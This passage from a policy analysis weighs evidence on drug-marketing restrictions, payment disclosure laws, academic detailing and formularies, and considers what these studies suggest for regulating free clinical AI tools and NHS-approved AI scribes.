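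The percentages in the table imply an odds ratio of only about 0.71 for Vyvanse, so the adjusted estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. For Invega the table gives the same 0.25 as the adjusted analysis, but only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the drug. King and colleagues also report larger effects at schools with stricter rules, but the differences are well within the margin of error for both Vyvanse (0.40 against 0.44) and Invega (0.21 against 0.25). The evidence that longer exposure helped is somewhat better. Among doctors who had spent at least half of medical school under the rules, the odds ratio for Vyvanse was 0.21.

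Many of the 14 schools had adopted the rules because of state law or military regulations, which makes it less likely that only schools already sceptical of drug companies had them. But the schools may have taught students about marketing at the same time, and King and colleagues can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the lessons.

Epstein, Asch and Barry (2013), in *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing*, describe a similar study of 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 specialist training programmes. About half had finished training in 2001, before the policies, and the rest in 2008. They sorted the programmes by how strict their policies were in 2008 and examined the psychiatrists' 2009 prescriptions.

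The 2008 graduates prescribed the two most heavily promoted antidepressants, Lexapro and Cymbalta, less often than the 2001 graduates, whatever their programme. The drop was 4.3 percentage points larger among graduates of the strictest programmes than among those of the least strict. The 2001 graduates prescribed the drugs at similar rates whichever kind of programme they had attended, so the strict programmes do not seem to have always produced more cautious doctors. But by 2008 those programmes may also have changed their teaching in other ways or begun to attract more sceptical trainees.

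Training under restrictions doesn't necessarily make doctors avoid company representatives later. Lexchin describes a Canadian study of internal medicine doctors. Those who had trained under rules limiting company access thought less of the information that representatives gave them, but they were as likely as the other doctors to have met a representative in the past year.

### New drugs, and two single clinics

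State gift bans seem to have had much larger effects than the hospital rules. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, analysed 189 million psychiatric prescriptions from 2005 to 2009 and followed four newly marketed drugs. In states that banned gifts, the drugs' market shares were between 39% and 83% lower than in states where companies could market freely. Laws that only required disclosure had smaller effects.

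These figures probably differ from Larkin's 8.7% because King and Bearman studied new drugs. Doctors have no habit of prescribing a new drug, so its sales probably depend more on promotion than an established drug's do. But only three states had banned most gifts, and they may differ from other states in ways that also reduce sales of expensive drugs. Three of the four drugs are the same three used in the medical school study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

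Two studies evaluated restrictions at single clinics. Spurling and Mansfield (2007), in *General practitioners and pharmaceutical sales representatives*, followed a practice in Inala, a disadvantaged part of Brisbane. Each doctor had been spending 40 minutes a month with representatives. The practice held 239 promotional items and 4,660 sample tablets, and Vioxx was the drug named most often on the promotional material.

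Staff at the practice then voted for new rules. Receptionists stopped making appointments for representatives and accepting their material, representatives lost access to the sample cupboard, and doctors could meet them only outside consulting hours. After three months the number of promotional items had fallen by 32%, to about 160, and the number of tablets by 59%, to about 1,900. The reductions lasted for at least nine months. The odds of prescribing a generic were 2.28 times their starting level after three months and 2.07 times after nine. For example, a practice where 20% of prescriptions were generic at the start would have reached about 36% after three months and 34% after nine.

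A university clinic that stopped accepting samples in 2001 saw a similar shift. Its generic share had fallen from 14% to 10% over the previous nine months, and in the first three months of 2002 it was 20%, according to American Medical News (2008). Neither evaluation had a comparison clinic. The doctors at Inala knew about the audit of their prescriptions, which may have made them more careful. At the university clinic, a popular drug lost its patent that winter, which could explain some of the increase.

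### What slower uptake costs

A rule that slows the spread of overpriced drugs may also slow the spread of useful ones. The systematic review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that doctors in places with restrictions took up new medicines less often and more slowly, especially in primary care.

Medical Xpress (2012) describes a study in which doctors who saw very few representatives took up to 4.6 times longer to start prescribing sitagliptin, a new diabetes drug, than doctors with a medium level of contact. They were also up to four times slower than doctors with low contact to cut back on rosiglitazone, another diabetes drug, after the US regulator added its most serious warning in 2007.

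A slow response to a warning is the more worrying result because it could directly harm patients. It is also plausible, because representatives of rival drugs had a strong incentive to spread the news. But "up to" means that these were the largest gaps, and the two results use different comparison groups. Doctors who see few representatives may also differ from others in many ways, such as working for organisations that limit their choice of drugs.

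How much patients lose from delay depends on how good the new drugs are. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* cites Prescrire's ratings of 1,038 new drugs and new uses of old drugs in France between 2006 and 2015. Prescrire judged 1.3% of them major advances, 52% "nothing new" and almost 17% products that should never have been on the market. A rule that delayed all of them equally would delay about 13 major advances and about 175 products that Prescrire thought should never have been sold. Prescrire rates drugs strictly, and one lifesaving drug could matter more than dozens of useless ones, so these counts alone don't show how much patients would lose.

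Doctors also have other ways to hear about a good drug. King and Bearman found that when a relatively beneficial drug reached the market in states with gift bans, influence between colleagues took the place of sales visits. If that holds generally, restrictions harm patients less than one would expect from the uptake figures. None of the studies of restrictions measured patients' health, so their benefit to patients is also uncertain.

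### Samples and the gap in gift laws

Alagha and Fugh-Berman write that laws on gifts to doctors always exclude samples, and that many doctors don't think of samples as gifts. Samples are the largest promotional expense for most drug companies. A company that can no longer buy lunch for a practice can still give it samples. During the Covid-19 pandemic the US regulator also let companies ship samples straight to patients. According to Lexchin, a survey in 2017 and 2018 found that just under 60% of American primary care practices had a sample cupboard.

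Rules for AI vendors could easily have the same gap. A rule modelled on gift laws might cover a $100 referral payment but not the free account that the payment promotes.

### Blocking AI tools at work

An employer can block AI websites on its network or forbid staff to use personal accounts for work. Unlike the drug rules, both measures ban the product itself. A doctor who no longer sees representatives can prescribe a similar drug, and her patient will usually do as well on it. If a doctor loses access to OpenEvidence, she may go back to a textbook, rely on memory or open another chatbot. We can therefore learn little from the drug studies about whether a block would improve her decisions.

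Rules on drug promotion are also easier to enforce than rules on AI tools. A drug representative has to come to the building, so receptionists at Inala could apply most of the policy, but a doctor can use an AI tool on a phone without any visit. Canale and Soulis point out that network monitoring misses laptops outside the company's network and can't detect AI models running on a user's own machine. A rule against personal accounts works only if staff obey it or the employer catches them, and police officers in several cities kept using Clearview without their chiefs' knowledge.

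Suppose a hospital's doctors ask an AI tool 100,000 questions a month, 70,000 of them on hospital computers. If the hospital blocks the tool and doctors move half of those 70,000 to their phones, total use falls by 35%, but the remaining 65,000 questions a month are all asked on devices the hospital can't monitor.

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a community bank employee who used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network would not stop someone using a phone on a mobile connection, but tighter access might keep customer data off the phone.

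### The claim that bans leave risk unchanged

Bello and Hastings also conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started, and Canale and Soulis repeat the finding as evidence that bans don't solve the problem. It comes from a model, not from data on employers. The model measures the share of standard AI safeguards that an employer can't enforce when staff use their own accounts. With *c* as the number of technical controls in place, out of a possible seven, the formula is:

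gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *c* / 7)

The starting value of 0.77 rests on an assumption that only a quarter of the safeguards' coverage survives when the account belongs to the employee. Applying the formula to the five levels in the model gives these results:

| Level | What the employer has | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A written ban | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | Informal guidance and limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 | 0.67 |
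| Guardrails | Approved tools, training, web filters and checks on outgoing data | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | Also controls on cloud services and logins, and named people responsible | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | All seven controls and continuous monitoring | 7 | 0.08 |

A written ban does not reduce the gap in this model because the model counts only technical controls. Prohibition is the model's baseline, so the gap would be 0.77 even if every employee obeyed the ban. Web filters, which are what most people mean by blocking, count as a control, and adding them to a ban would lower the gap to 0.67. The finding is therefore not evidence against blocking. Bello and Hastings describe their model as directional rather than empirical.

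They also cite Samsung, which banned AI chatbots in 2023 after three engineers put confidential material into ChatGPT within about 20 days. That explains why Samsung wanted a ban but not whether the ban worked. The Clearview cases and the interviews with Australian organisations are better evidence that people keep using banned tools, though they don't show how much use a ban prevents. A vendor that verifies its users could measure this by comparing how many questions doctors asked before and after their hospital blocked the tool.

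### Restricting the promotion instead

The closest equivalent to the drug rules would restrict how vendors promote an AI tool but leave the tool available. Prescribing at Larkin's centres changed even though representatives could still visit, and the most common rule there concerned meals and small gifts. A hospital could let doctors use an AI tool but forbid them to accept payments for recruiting colleagues, and require a version without drug advertisements before connecting it to patient records. Such rules would be easier to defend to staff than a ban, because staff could keep a tool they find useful. But they would not reduce the use that comes from the tool being free and convenient, which may be most of its use.

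Schools have more control, at least on campus. A law school can decline Harvey's free accounts, and a university can bar student ambassadors from running events, although students can still sign up for ordinary chatbots. The medical school studies suggest that early rules can affect choices years later. But a law school that keeps AI out altogether can't show students the AI's mistakes while a teacher is checking their work. It could avoid much of this problem by having students do the same exercise with two competing products, so that neither vendor becomes the default.

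## Public disclosure of payments

Governments can require companies to disclose gifts instead of forbidding them. Under a sunshine law, a drug company may still buy a doctor lunch, but it must report the lunch to the government, and the public can usually find out which doctor received it and what it cost.

### What the laws require

Minnesota passed the first American sunshine law in 1994. Vermont, Maine, West Virginia, the District of Columbia and Massachusetts followed, and Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. The figures in this table come from *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025), which compares the laws.

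| Law | Years in force | Payments companies report | What the public can see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 1994–2013 | $100 or more | Records on request by email | $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | 2003–2011 | $25 or more | Totals only, as PDF files | $1,000 plus legal fees |
| West Virginia | 2004–2011 | $100 or more | Totals only, without doctors' names | None defined |
| Massachusetts | Since 2009 | $50 or more | An online database of individual payments | $5,000 per violation |
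| Federal | Since 2013 | $10 or more, rising with inflation | A searchable database that anyone can download | $1.15 million combined |

Alongside its gift ban, Massachusetts limited meals and made companies adopt a code of conduct with staff training and yearly audits.

Companies began recording payments under the federal act in August 2013, and the federal agency CMS published the first data on its Open Payments website in September 2014. Each entry lists the recipient's name, date, value, type of payment and any related product. Since 2021 companies have also reported payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. In 2026 they must report any item worth at least $13.82, and smaller items once a recipient's total for the year passes $138.13 (CMS's *Data Collection*). The records for 2025 cover $14.67 billion from 1,833 companies (CMS's *Data Overview*).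 Most of that was research funding, while meals, fees, travel and similar payments came to $3.92 billion.

The federal act excludes drug samples meant for patients, but the laws in Maine and the District of Columbia counted them.

Lexchin names only France and Portugal as other countries that legally require companies to disclose payments. France's Bertrand Law, which followed the Mediator scandal, covers benefits worth €10 or more. Cheng and colleagues call it one of Europe's most comprehensive, though the public can't fully search or download the data. They list Portugal among countries whose laws vary in threshold, coverage and public access. In most other places an industry association runs the database, and doctors can often refuse to be named. In Britain, companies attribute only an estimated 55% of payments to a named person.

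### Who looks at the data

Disclosure could work in three ways. Companies might cut payments to protect their reputations, doctors might refuse money they would be embarrassed to see published, and patients might look up their doctor and treat her advice more cautiously. The first two could work even if nobody used the data, as long as companies and doctors feared that somebody would.

Patients say they want to know about payments to their doctors. In a survey of 1,005 Americans described in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% said that knowing about a doctor's dinners and lecture fees was somewhat or very important when choosing one. But respondents were first told that such benefits can affect prescribing, which probably raised that figure. However, *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues,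 2019) reports that fewer than 5% of American adults know about their own doctor's payments or have used the disclosure website.

Kanter and colleagues also surveyed 1,388 people in 2014 and again in 2016, all of whom had kept the same doctor. Trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with states where payments were already public. It fell whether or not people knew that their doctor had taken money, perhaps because they had seen news coverage of large payments, so doctors who took no money may also have lost some trust. The drop is small, and the estimate depends on only 144 people in the comparison states.

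Companies can use the data as well. In July 2026 MedScout (2026) launched a free website that lets anyone search Open Payments by brand, along with a report that pairs payments for 23 branded products with growth in their prescriptions. A patient could use the site to check on her doctor, and a drug company could use it to see what its rivals spend.

### What happened to payments

The evidence that disclosure reduces payments is mixed, and the clearest reductions are in meals. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared payments by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019 in Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with those in neighbouring states without such laws. After the federal act, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by nearly 900 a year more in the average neighbouring state than in Massachusetts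 or Minnesota. Travel payments showed no clear change.

Their 2025 paper used the same method to judge the older state laws. When the federal act began, travel payments fell 44% further in Maryland than in Massachusetts. They interpret this difference as the reduction that the Massachusetts law had already achieved. But each comparison used only two states over four years, and this was the only one of 16 estimates to pass their test for statistical significance. If the 16 tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 56% chance of at least one passing (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Their earlier study also found no such effect on travel when it compared Massachusetts with its neighbours.

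In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) examined 29 months of payments to 50,000 physicians for 16 brands of diabetes drug. Publishing the data online made no significant difference to the average monthly payment, but payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for physicians who prescribed heavily.

Lexchin describes a similar divide between small and large payments. From 2014 to 2018, the proportion of doctors receiving payments fell in every specialty, but those who received more than $50,000 a year continued to receive as much or more. Over the act's first five years, payments from 20 big-spending medical technology companies more than tripled. Disclosure didn't prevent that rise, though it probably didn't cause it.

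Companies paid 624,730 physicians in the 50 states in 2014, and Open Payments lists 667,898 for 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, and the number of doctors has grown, but industry payments to physicians are clearly still common after more than a decade of public disclosure.

### What happened to prescribing

Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues studied the early disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia, comparing each state with two similar states that had no such law. According to Psychiatric News, prescriptions for brand-name statins and antidepressants in Maine fell by 0.8% to 5.3% relative to the comparison states, which the researchers called negligible. West Virginia showed no significant change. The public could see only totals in both states, so individual doctors had little reason to fear exposure.

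Prescribing fell in Massachusetts after a state law let the public see drug companies' payments to individual doctors. *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), by Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, compared doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it, and found declines in prescriptions for all three drug classes studied, which were statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin compared about 2,700 doctors at Massachusetts academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states. They estimated that the law led to 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs over two years, a fall of about 4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*.

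Both Massachusetts studies found that prescribing fell, but by very different amounts. An early draft of Guo's study estimated that prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 48% to 59%, according to U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*. That is too large to be plausible as an effect of disclosure, and Chao and Larkin's 4% is easier to believe. Even if payments raise a doctor's statin prescribing by 73%, the largest estimate mentioned earlier, ending them all would cut it by only 42% (0.73 / 1.73), and many doctors received no payments. Prescriptions for generics also fell, although no sales representative was promoting them. Doctors may have been prescribing less of everything, or something else may have changed in the insurance records that Guo and colleagues used.

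Chao and Larkin also found that the decline came mostly from doctors who accepted little or nothing. Those who took the most meals and fees did not change their prescribing, although they prescribed more of the marketed drugs than the average doctor. The law had less effect on drugs on the market for a year or less, which is some evidence against the industry's claim that visits mainly inform doctors about new treatments.

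The best test of the federal rules used their extension in 2021 to nurse practitioners and other clinicians. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared 440,136 of these clinicians with physicians, whom the act already covered. The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than physicians' did. Nadeem and colleagues consider this too small to matter clinically. They also had to adjust for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021. But generics already made up about 87% of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions, so a 0.23-point rise is a reduction of nearly 2% in the brand-name share, about half of Chao and Larkin's estimate.

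Lexchin concludes that there is no evidence that Open Payments has changed how doctors prescribe. His conclusion is compatible with the Massachusetts findings because it concerns the federal database, while the Massachusetts law also included a gift ban, which King and Bearman found more effective than disclosure alone. It is a little too strong even for the federal act, since Nadeem and colleagues found a tiny effect and cite earlier work linking the act to fewer brand-name prescriptions in some drug classes and areas. Disclosure alone probably reduces brand-name prescribing by a few per cent at most, and least among the doctors who receive the most money.

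### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

In an experiment reported in their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked some participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other participants could examine the jar closely and advise them. The estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimate was higher, which gave them a conflict of interest.

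Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 for those who didn't know, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate.

Lexchin suggests that such results may occur because advisers exaggerate, expecting their audience to discount what they say, or because they feel that being honest about the conflict entitles them to pursue their own interest. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict trust the advice less but can feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser is corrupt. That pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide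 in private.

Later experiments qualify the 2005 result. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure had little effect on either advisers or the people they advised. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, disclosure led them to avoid conflicts so that they would have nothing to declare.

Doctors can refuse a lunch, so the 2014 experiment is closer to their situation than the coin jar experiment is. It also fits the finding that disclosure mostly affected doctors who took little, since a lunch is easier to give up than a $50,000 consulting contract. Patients are also in a different position from the people in the coin jar experiment, because they can look up payments at home in Open Payments, a third-party source. The 2005 warning applies better to a doctor who mentions her speaking fees during a consultation, or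 to a conference speaker who lists them on a slide. According to Lexchin, such slides stay on screen for a median of two seconds.

### What the data were good for

Open Payments let researchers measure influence that had been largely hidden. DeJong's study of meals and Agha and Zeltzer's study of influence between colleagues both depended on records of who received what and when.

The database also lets anyone check the financial conflicts that doctors declare against the payments they received. Lexchin cites a study of 270 American doctors who wrote clinical guidelines published in 2020. Of these, 101 declared no financial conflicts although companies had paid them. A hospital could run the same check on members of its formulary committee in an afternoon.

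These uses don't require patients to visit the website or doctors to change their habits. But the government estimated that companies would spend $180 million a year complying with the act, about 5% of the $3.92 billion in meals, fees and similar payments for 2025. That would be a lot to pay if the database were judged only by its effect on prescribing, a change of perhaps 2%.

### Which AI vendors must report

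The Sunshine Act covers AI companies only if they make a certain kind of product. Under eCFR's *§ 403.902 Definitions*, the online text of the federal regulation, a reporting manufacturer is one that makes a covered drug, device, biological or medical supply. Software counts as a covered device only if it passes two tests:

- Medicare or Medicaid can pay for it, either separately or as part of a bundled payment such as a hospital stay.
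- The law requires its maker to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or to notify the agency, before selling it.

A company that sells an FDA-cleared program for reading heart scans will usually pass both tests. In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) searched Open Payments for companies that sell AI medical devices. They found that these companies paid 46,315 clinicians $59.3 million from 2017 to 2023, an average of about $1,280. Yearly payments rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, and nearly all the recipients had accepted food or drink. Only 95 of the 390 companies on the FDA's list of AI devices appeared in the data. Bergman and colleagues believe the others made no payments, which is plausible because a company that has sought FDA authorisation can hardly be unaware that its product is regulated.

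The act does not appear to cover OpenEvidence or ChatGPT for Clinicians, because neither is an FDA-authorised device. When Bergman and colleagues wrote, no authorised device used a large language model, and the FDA had not regulated AI scribes. Open Payments therefore has no record of the tools that have spread fastest through free accounts.

A large technology company could avoid most reporting even if it made a covered device. A manufacturer must normally report everything it gives clinicians, including gifts unrelated to its covered products. But if covered products bring in less than 10% of its revenue, it reports only payments related to those products. A company that earned $100 billion a year, including $200 million from a cleared heart monitor, could give every doctor in the country an unrelated chatbot without reporting it.

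The type of gift also matters. The next table applies the rules in eCFR's *Reports of payments or other transfers of value to covered recipients* to common offers. The last column assumes that the 10% exception does not apply.

| Offer | Vendor with no covered product | Maker of a covered device |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of the device for up to 90 days a year | Not reportable | Not reportable, as a short-term loan |
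| Free account all year | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as a gift or a long-term loan |
| Continuing education credits | Not reportable | Probably reportable once their value passes the threshold |
| $100 to a doctor for recruiting a colleague | Not reportable | Reportable |
| $100 to a student ambassador | Not reportable | Not reportable, because students are not covered recipients |

Some of these answers are uncertain. The rules exclude discounts, so a vendor might argue that a free account is a 100% discount. It would also have to put a value on the account. UpToDate's price of around $500 a seat suggests that a comparable account would easily exceed the $13.82 threshold. A learning credit might be worth little, but if each search earned half a credit worth $5, a doctor would pass the annual threshold after 28 searches. The act does not cover lawyers, police officers or teachers.

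Advertising money also mostly falls outside the disclosure rules. A drug company that pays for ads helps to fund the doctor's free account, but the regulation counts this as an indirect payment only if the company requires, instructs or otherwise causes the third party to give something to a covered recipient. Buying an ad probably doesn't meet that test, though paying for accounts for 500 named cardiologists would.

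Congress could extend the act to every vendor of clinical AI, and some vendors could comply fairly easily. OpenAI, for example, requires clinicians to provide their National Provider Identifier (Aguilar, 2026, *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*), which Open Payments also uses. But patients would learn very little from the entries, because most doctors would have the same free account listed at the same value.

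It would be more useful to require AI vendors to report how much each drug company paid them, for which drug, in which month and to reach which specialties. Researchers could then compare targeted doctors' prescribing before and after a campaign, much as they now do with meals. Referral payments and ambassador fees would still be worth reporting by name, since few professionals receive them and a colleague who hears the recommendation may not know about the money.

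## Independent education, approved lists and enforcement

Disclosure lets the public see that a company paid a doctor, but it doesn't help the doctor judge the company's drug. Health systems have tried to help doctors do so with independent advice. They have also limited which drugs insurers will pay for and prosecuted companies that paid for prescriptions.

### Educators who work like sales representatives

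In academic detailing, independent educators, usually pharmacists, nurses or physicians, visit prescribers. Jerry Avorn, a Harvard physician, coined the term in the 1980s and developed the method with his colleague Stephen Soumerai. According to *A pilot study evaluating alternative approaches of academic detailing*, Avorn and Soumerai advise the educator to pick one problem, find out why the doctor prescribes as she does, discuss both sides of the question, leave a short illustrated handout, and return to reinforce the message.

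Avorn and Soumerai published a randomised trial of the method in 1983, covering 435 doctors in four American states. It targeted drugs that the researchers considered overused, including the painkiller propoxyphene. One group of doctors received pharmacist visits and mailed leaflets, another received only the leaflets, and a third received neither. The visited doctors cut their prescribing of the target drugs by 14% compared with doctors who received nothing, while leaflets alone made no significant difference.

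*Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* adds that prescribing changed more when the pharmacist made more follow-up visits. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because doctors who welcomed a second visit may have been readier to change anyway. Warnings about propoxyphene from the manufacturer's own representatives had no detectable effect, so who gives the warning may matter as well as how it is given.

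Later trials found smaller but fairly consistent effects. *Educational outreach visits* (2007) is a Cochrane review of 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the comparisons that measured prescribing, visits raised the share of decisions that followed recommended practice by a median of 4.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.0 and 6.5 points.

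*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies published since then. Of the 36 with the lowest risk of bias, 25 found a significant improvement in at least one prescribing measure, and the median change was 4.0 points. But 26 of the 36 combined the visits with something else, such as feedback on the doctor's own prescribing, so visits alone may achieve less. Avorn is one of the reviewers, and another works for Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs such visits. Their estimate is slightly lower than Cochrane's, which makes it less likely that these ties inflated it.

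A gain of four or five points is larger than the 1.67 points that promoted drugs lost when academic medical centres restricted sales visits. The comparison favours academic detailing, though, because trial designers choose problems where prescribing has room to improve. It is also unclear how long the gains last. Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) called the long-term effects "still uncertain" in *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, when they set up an 18-month trial in Portugal.

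Visits are expensive because each one takes a trained person's time. If an educator makes 800 visits a year and costs $150,000, including travel, seeing each of the 556,200 physicians in the JAMA study of OpenEvidence twice a year would take about 1,390 educators and cost about $209 million. That is less than 5% of what American drug companies spent on detailing in 2000, but somebody who doesn't profit from prescriptions would have to pay it. A national service can reach many doctors. Belgium's academic detailing service had visited at least 3,529 general practices before one recent trial, according to *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing*, though Belgians still disagree about whether it improves prescribing.

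### Independent advice on AI tools

Doctors get little independent help with AI. In a 2025 survey of British general practitioners (GPs), a quarter used generative AI in clinical work, but 95% reported no professional training in it (Uppsala University, *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

Some individuals have tried to fill the gap. In April 2026 Ram Paragi of LSU Health, a university health system in Louisiana, wrote *OpenEvidence Assessment* for department heads, doctors and students at several of the state's hospitals. It covers the tool's evidence, how it fails and how hospitals might govern it. Paragi labels it a personal educational assessment, not an institutional mandate. Such work can date quickly, and OpenEvidence announced three new models five months later.

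A proper service would therefore need to test each new version on questions doctors really ask, which is more than one person can do. It would also need money from outside the industry. *Professional medical education approaches* warns that funders with a conflict of interest can bias educational visits, and an AI vendor paying for lessons about its own product would have such a conflict.

The educator's message would also be different. A pharmacist can tell a doctor which blood pressure drug to start with, and the doctor can act on that for years. An AI educator would be trying to change a habit, such as opening the cited paper before relying on an unfamiliar dose. In the Cochrane review, the effect of visits varied much more for behaviour other than prescribing, with the middle half of results between 3.6 and 16.0 points. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour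 course, so one short visit is unlikely to solve the problem, but even a modest gain would be useful. If 600,000 wrong answers reach doctors each month and visits raise the share they catch from 40% to 45%, 30,000 fewer would get through.

AI tools can also do part of the work of academic detailing, which is meant to bring evidence to busy doctors. OpenEvidence's sources include Cochrane reviews, according to *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues. Doctors can use the tool for free at any hour, but they would still need someone else to tell them how often it gets the evidence wrong.

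### How approved lists weaken marketing

An insurer can refuse to pay for a drug that is not on its formulary, or charge the patient more for it. It can also require prior authorisation, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's agreement before it pays.

In 2003, Haiden Huskamp and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on an employer whose insurance plan raised what patients paid for drugs, most of all for those outside its preferred list. Among patients taking a non-preferred statin, 49% switched to a preferred one, compared with 17% in a comparison group. However, 21% stopped taking statins altogether, compared with 11%, so the plan probably harmed some patients.

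Michael Fischer and colleagues studied state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, in the same journal in 2004. In programmes that began to require prior authorisation for the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, that class's share of anti-inflammatory prescribing fell by 15%. The makers were promoting these drugs heavily at the time, partly through free samples.

Formularies should weaken the effect of samples in particular, because a doctor has less reason to start a patient on a drug if she knows his insurer won't pay for it later. It is uncertain how much of the fall in Medicaid prescribing happened this way, because Fischer's team measured prescribing as a whole.

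American insurers' formulary committees often work with little transparency and incomplete evidence on long-term outcomes, according to Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. Drug companies can also reach formulary committees through doctors, who are more likely to ask their hospital to list a company's drugs if they have met its representatives.

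Hospitals can keep lists of approved AI tools in the same way, but they can't enforce a list by refusing to pay when a product is free. Pennic reports that OpenEvidence's December offer has no licence or integration fees, so a hospital has to rely on its control of patient records and its own network. A hospital that approves the tool should also decide which features to allow, because the package includes learning credits.

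### The NHS notice on AI scribes

The English NHS tried something close to a national formulary for AI scribes in April 2025, when it published guidance that promoted their benefits and set minimum standards. BusinessCloud reported that doctors were already using several unapproved scribes, often on free trials or without a formal contract.

On 9 June Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, sent NHS organisations a priority notification. He wrote that scribes which broke the rules were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that several vendors were approaching NHS organisations, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. He told organisations to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards. Liability for using such a product would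 fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* relates. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written for the committees that represent GPs, sets out what a practice must do:

- Use only scribes that meet NHS standards and have class 1 medical device status.
- Complete a clinical safety assessment before using one.
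- Complete a data protection assessment before using one.

The notice left doctors with the hard task of finding out which products qualified. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* examined 121 scribes and found that only 46 were clearly available in the UK or to the NHS. It concluded that clinicians may struggle to verify which scribes are registered devices or meet NHS safety standards.

NHS England responded to this problem on 16 January 2026 with a public registry of 19 suppliers, announced in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By October it listed 30. Price-Forbes called it a "tactical response" to the NHS's existing use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. To join, a supplier must show its device registration, a completed assessment against the NHS's standards for digital products,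 and evidence that its scribe has brought benefits in the kind of NHS setting it is meant for.

The registry involves much less scrutiny than a drug formulary. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the paperwork is complete. It endorses none of them and leaves the decision to each local organisation, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Class 1 is also the lowest-risk device category, and its manufacturers normally declare their own compliance. The guidance does restrict free trials. A pilot can last no more than four months and cannot be used to bypass the rules. The guidance also tells organisations to collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which few doctors with a free account could do.

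### Whether doctors switched

The best evidence on how GPs responded comes from Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*. They surveyed 598 British GPs in September and October 2025, about three months after the notice and before the registry existed. They found that 40% were using a scribe and 23% had used one but stopped. Of the 136 who had stopped, 12 (8.8%) gave an official request to stop as a reason.

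| Reason for stopping (more than one allowed) | Share of former users |
|---|---|
| Lack of support from the practice | 32.4% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 27.9% |
| Scribe no longer available | 17.6% |
| Concerns about using scribes | 14.7% |
| High costs | 14.7% |
| Official request to stop | 8.8% |

The 8.8% figure may understate the notice's effect. Former users had stopped an average of 6.6 months before the survey, or around March, which means many had given up their scribes before Price-Forbes wrote. The notice also stressed liability, and some doctors who gave liability as their reason for stopping may have had the notice in mind. Practices that withdrew support may also have been reacting to it.

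Many other GPs may have had no reason to switch, because the two most popular scribes, Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe, are both on the registry today. The notice and the registry may therefore have done more to make companies complete their paperwork than to move doctors to better products, though that would still be an achievement. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a separate survey in August 2025, found that 86% of the GPs using scribes used Heidi. About a third of the users said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications.

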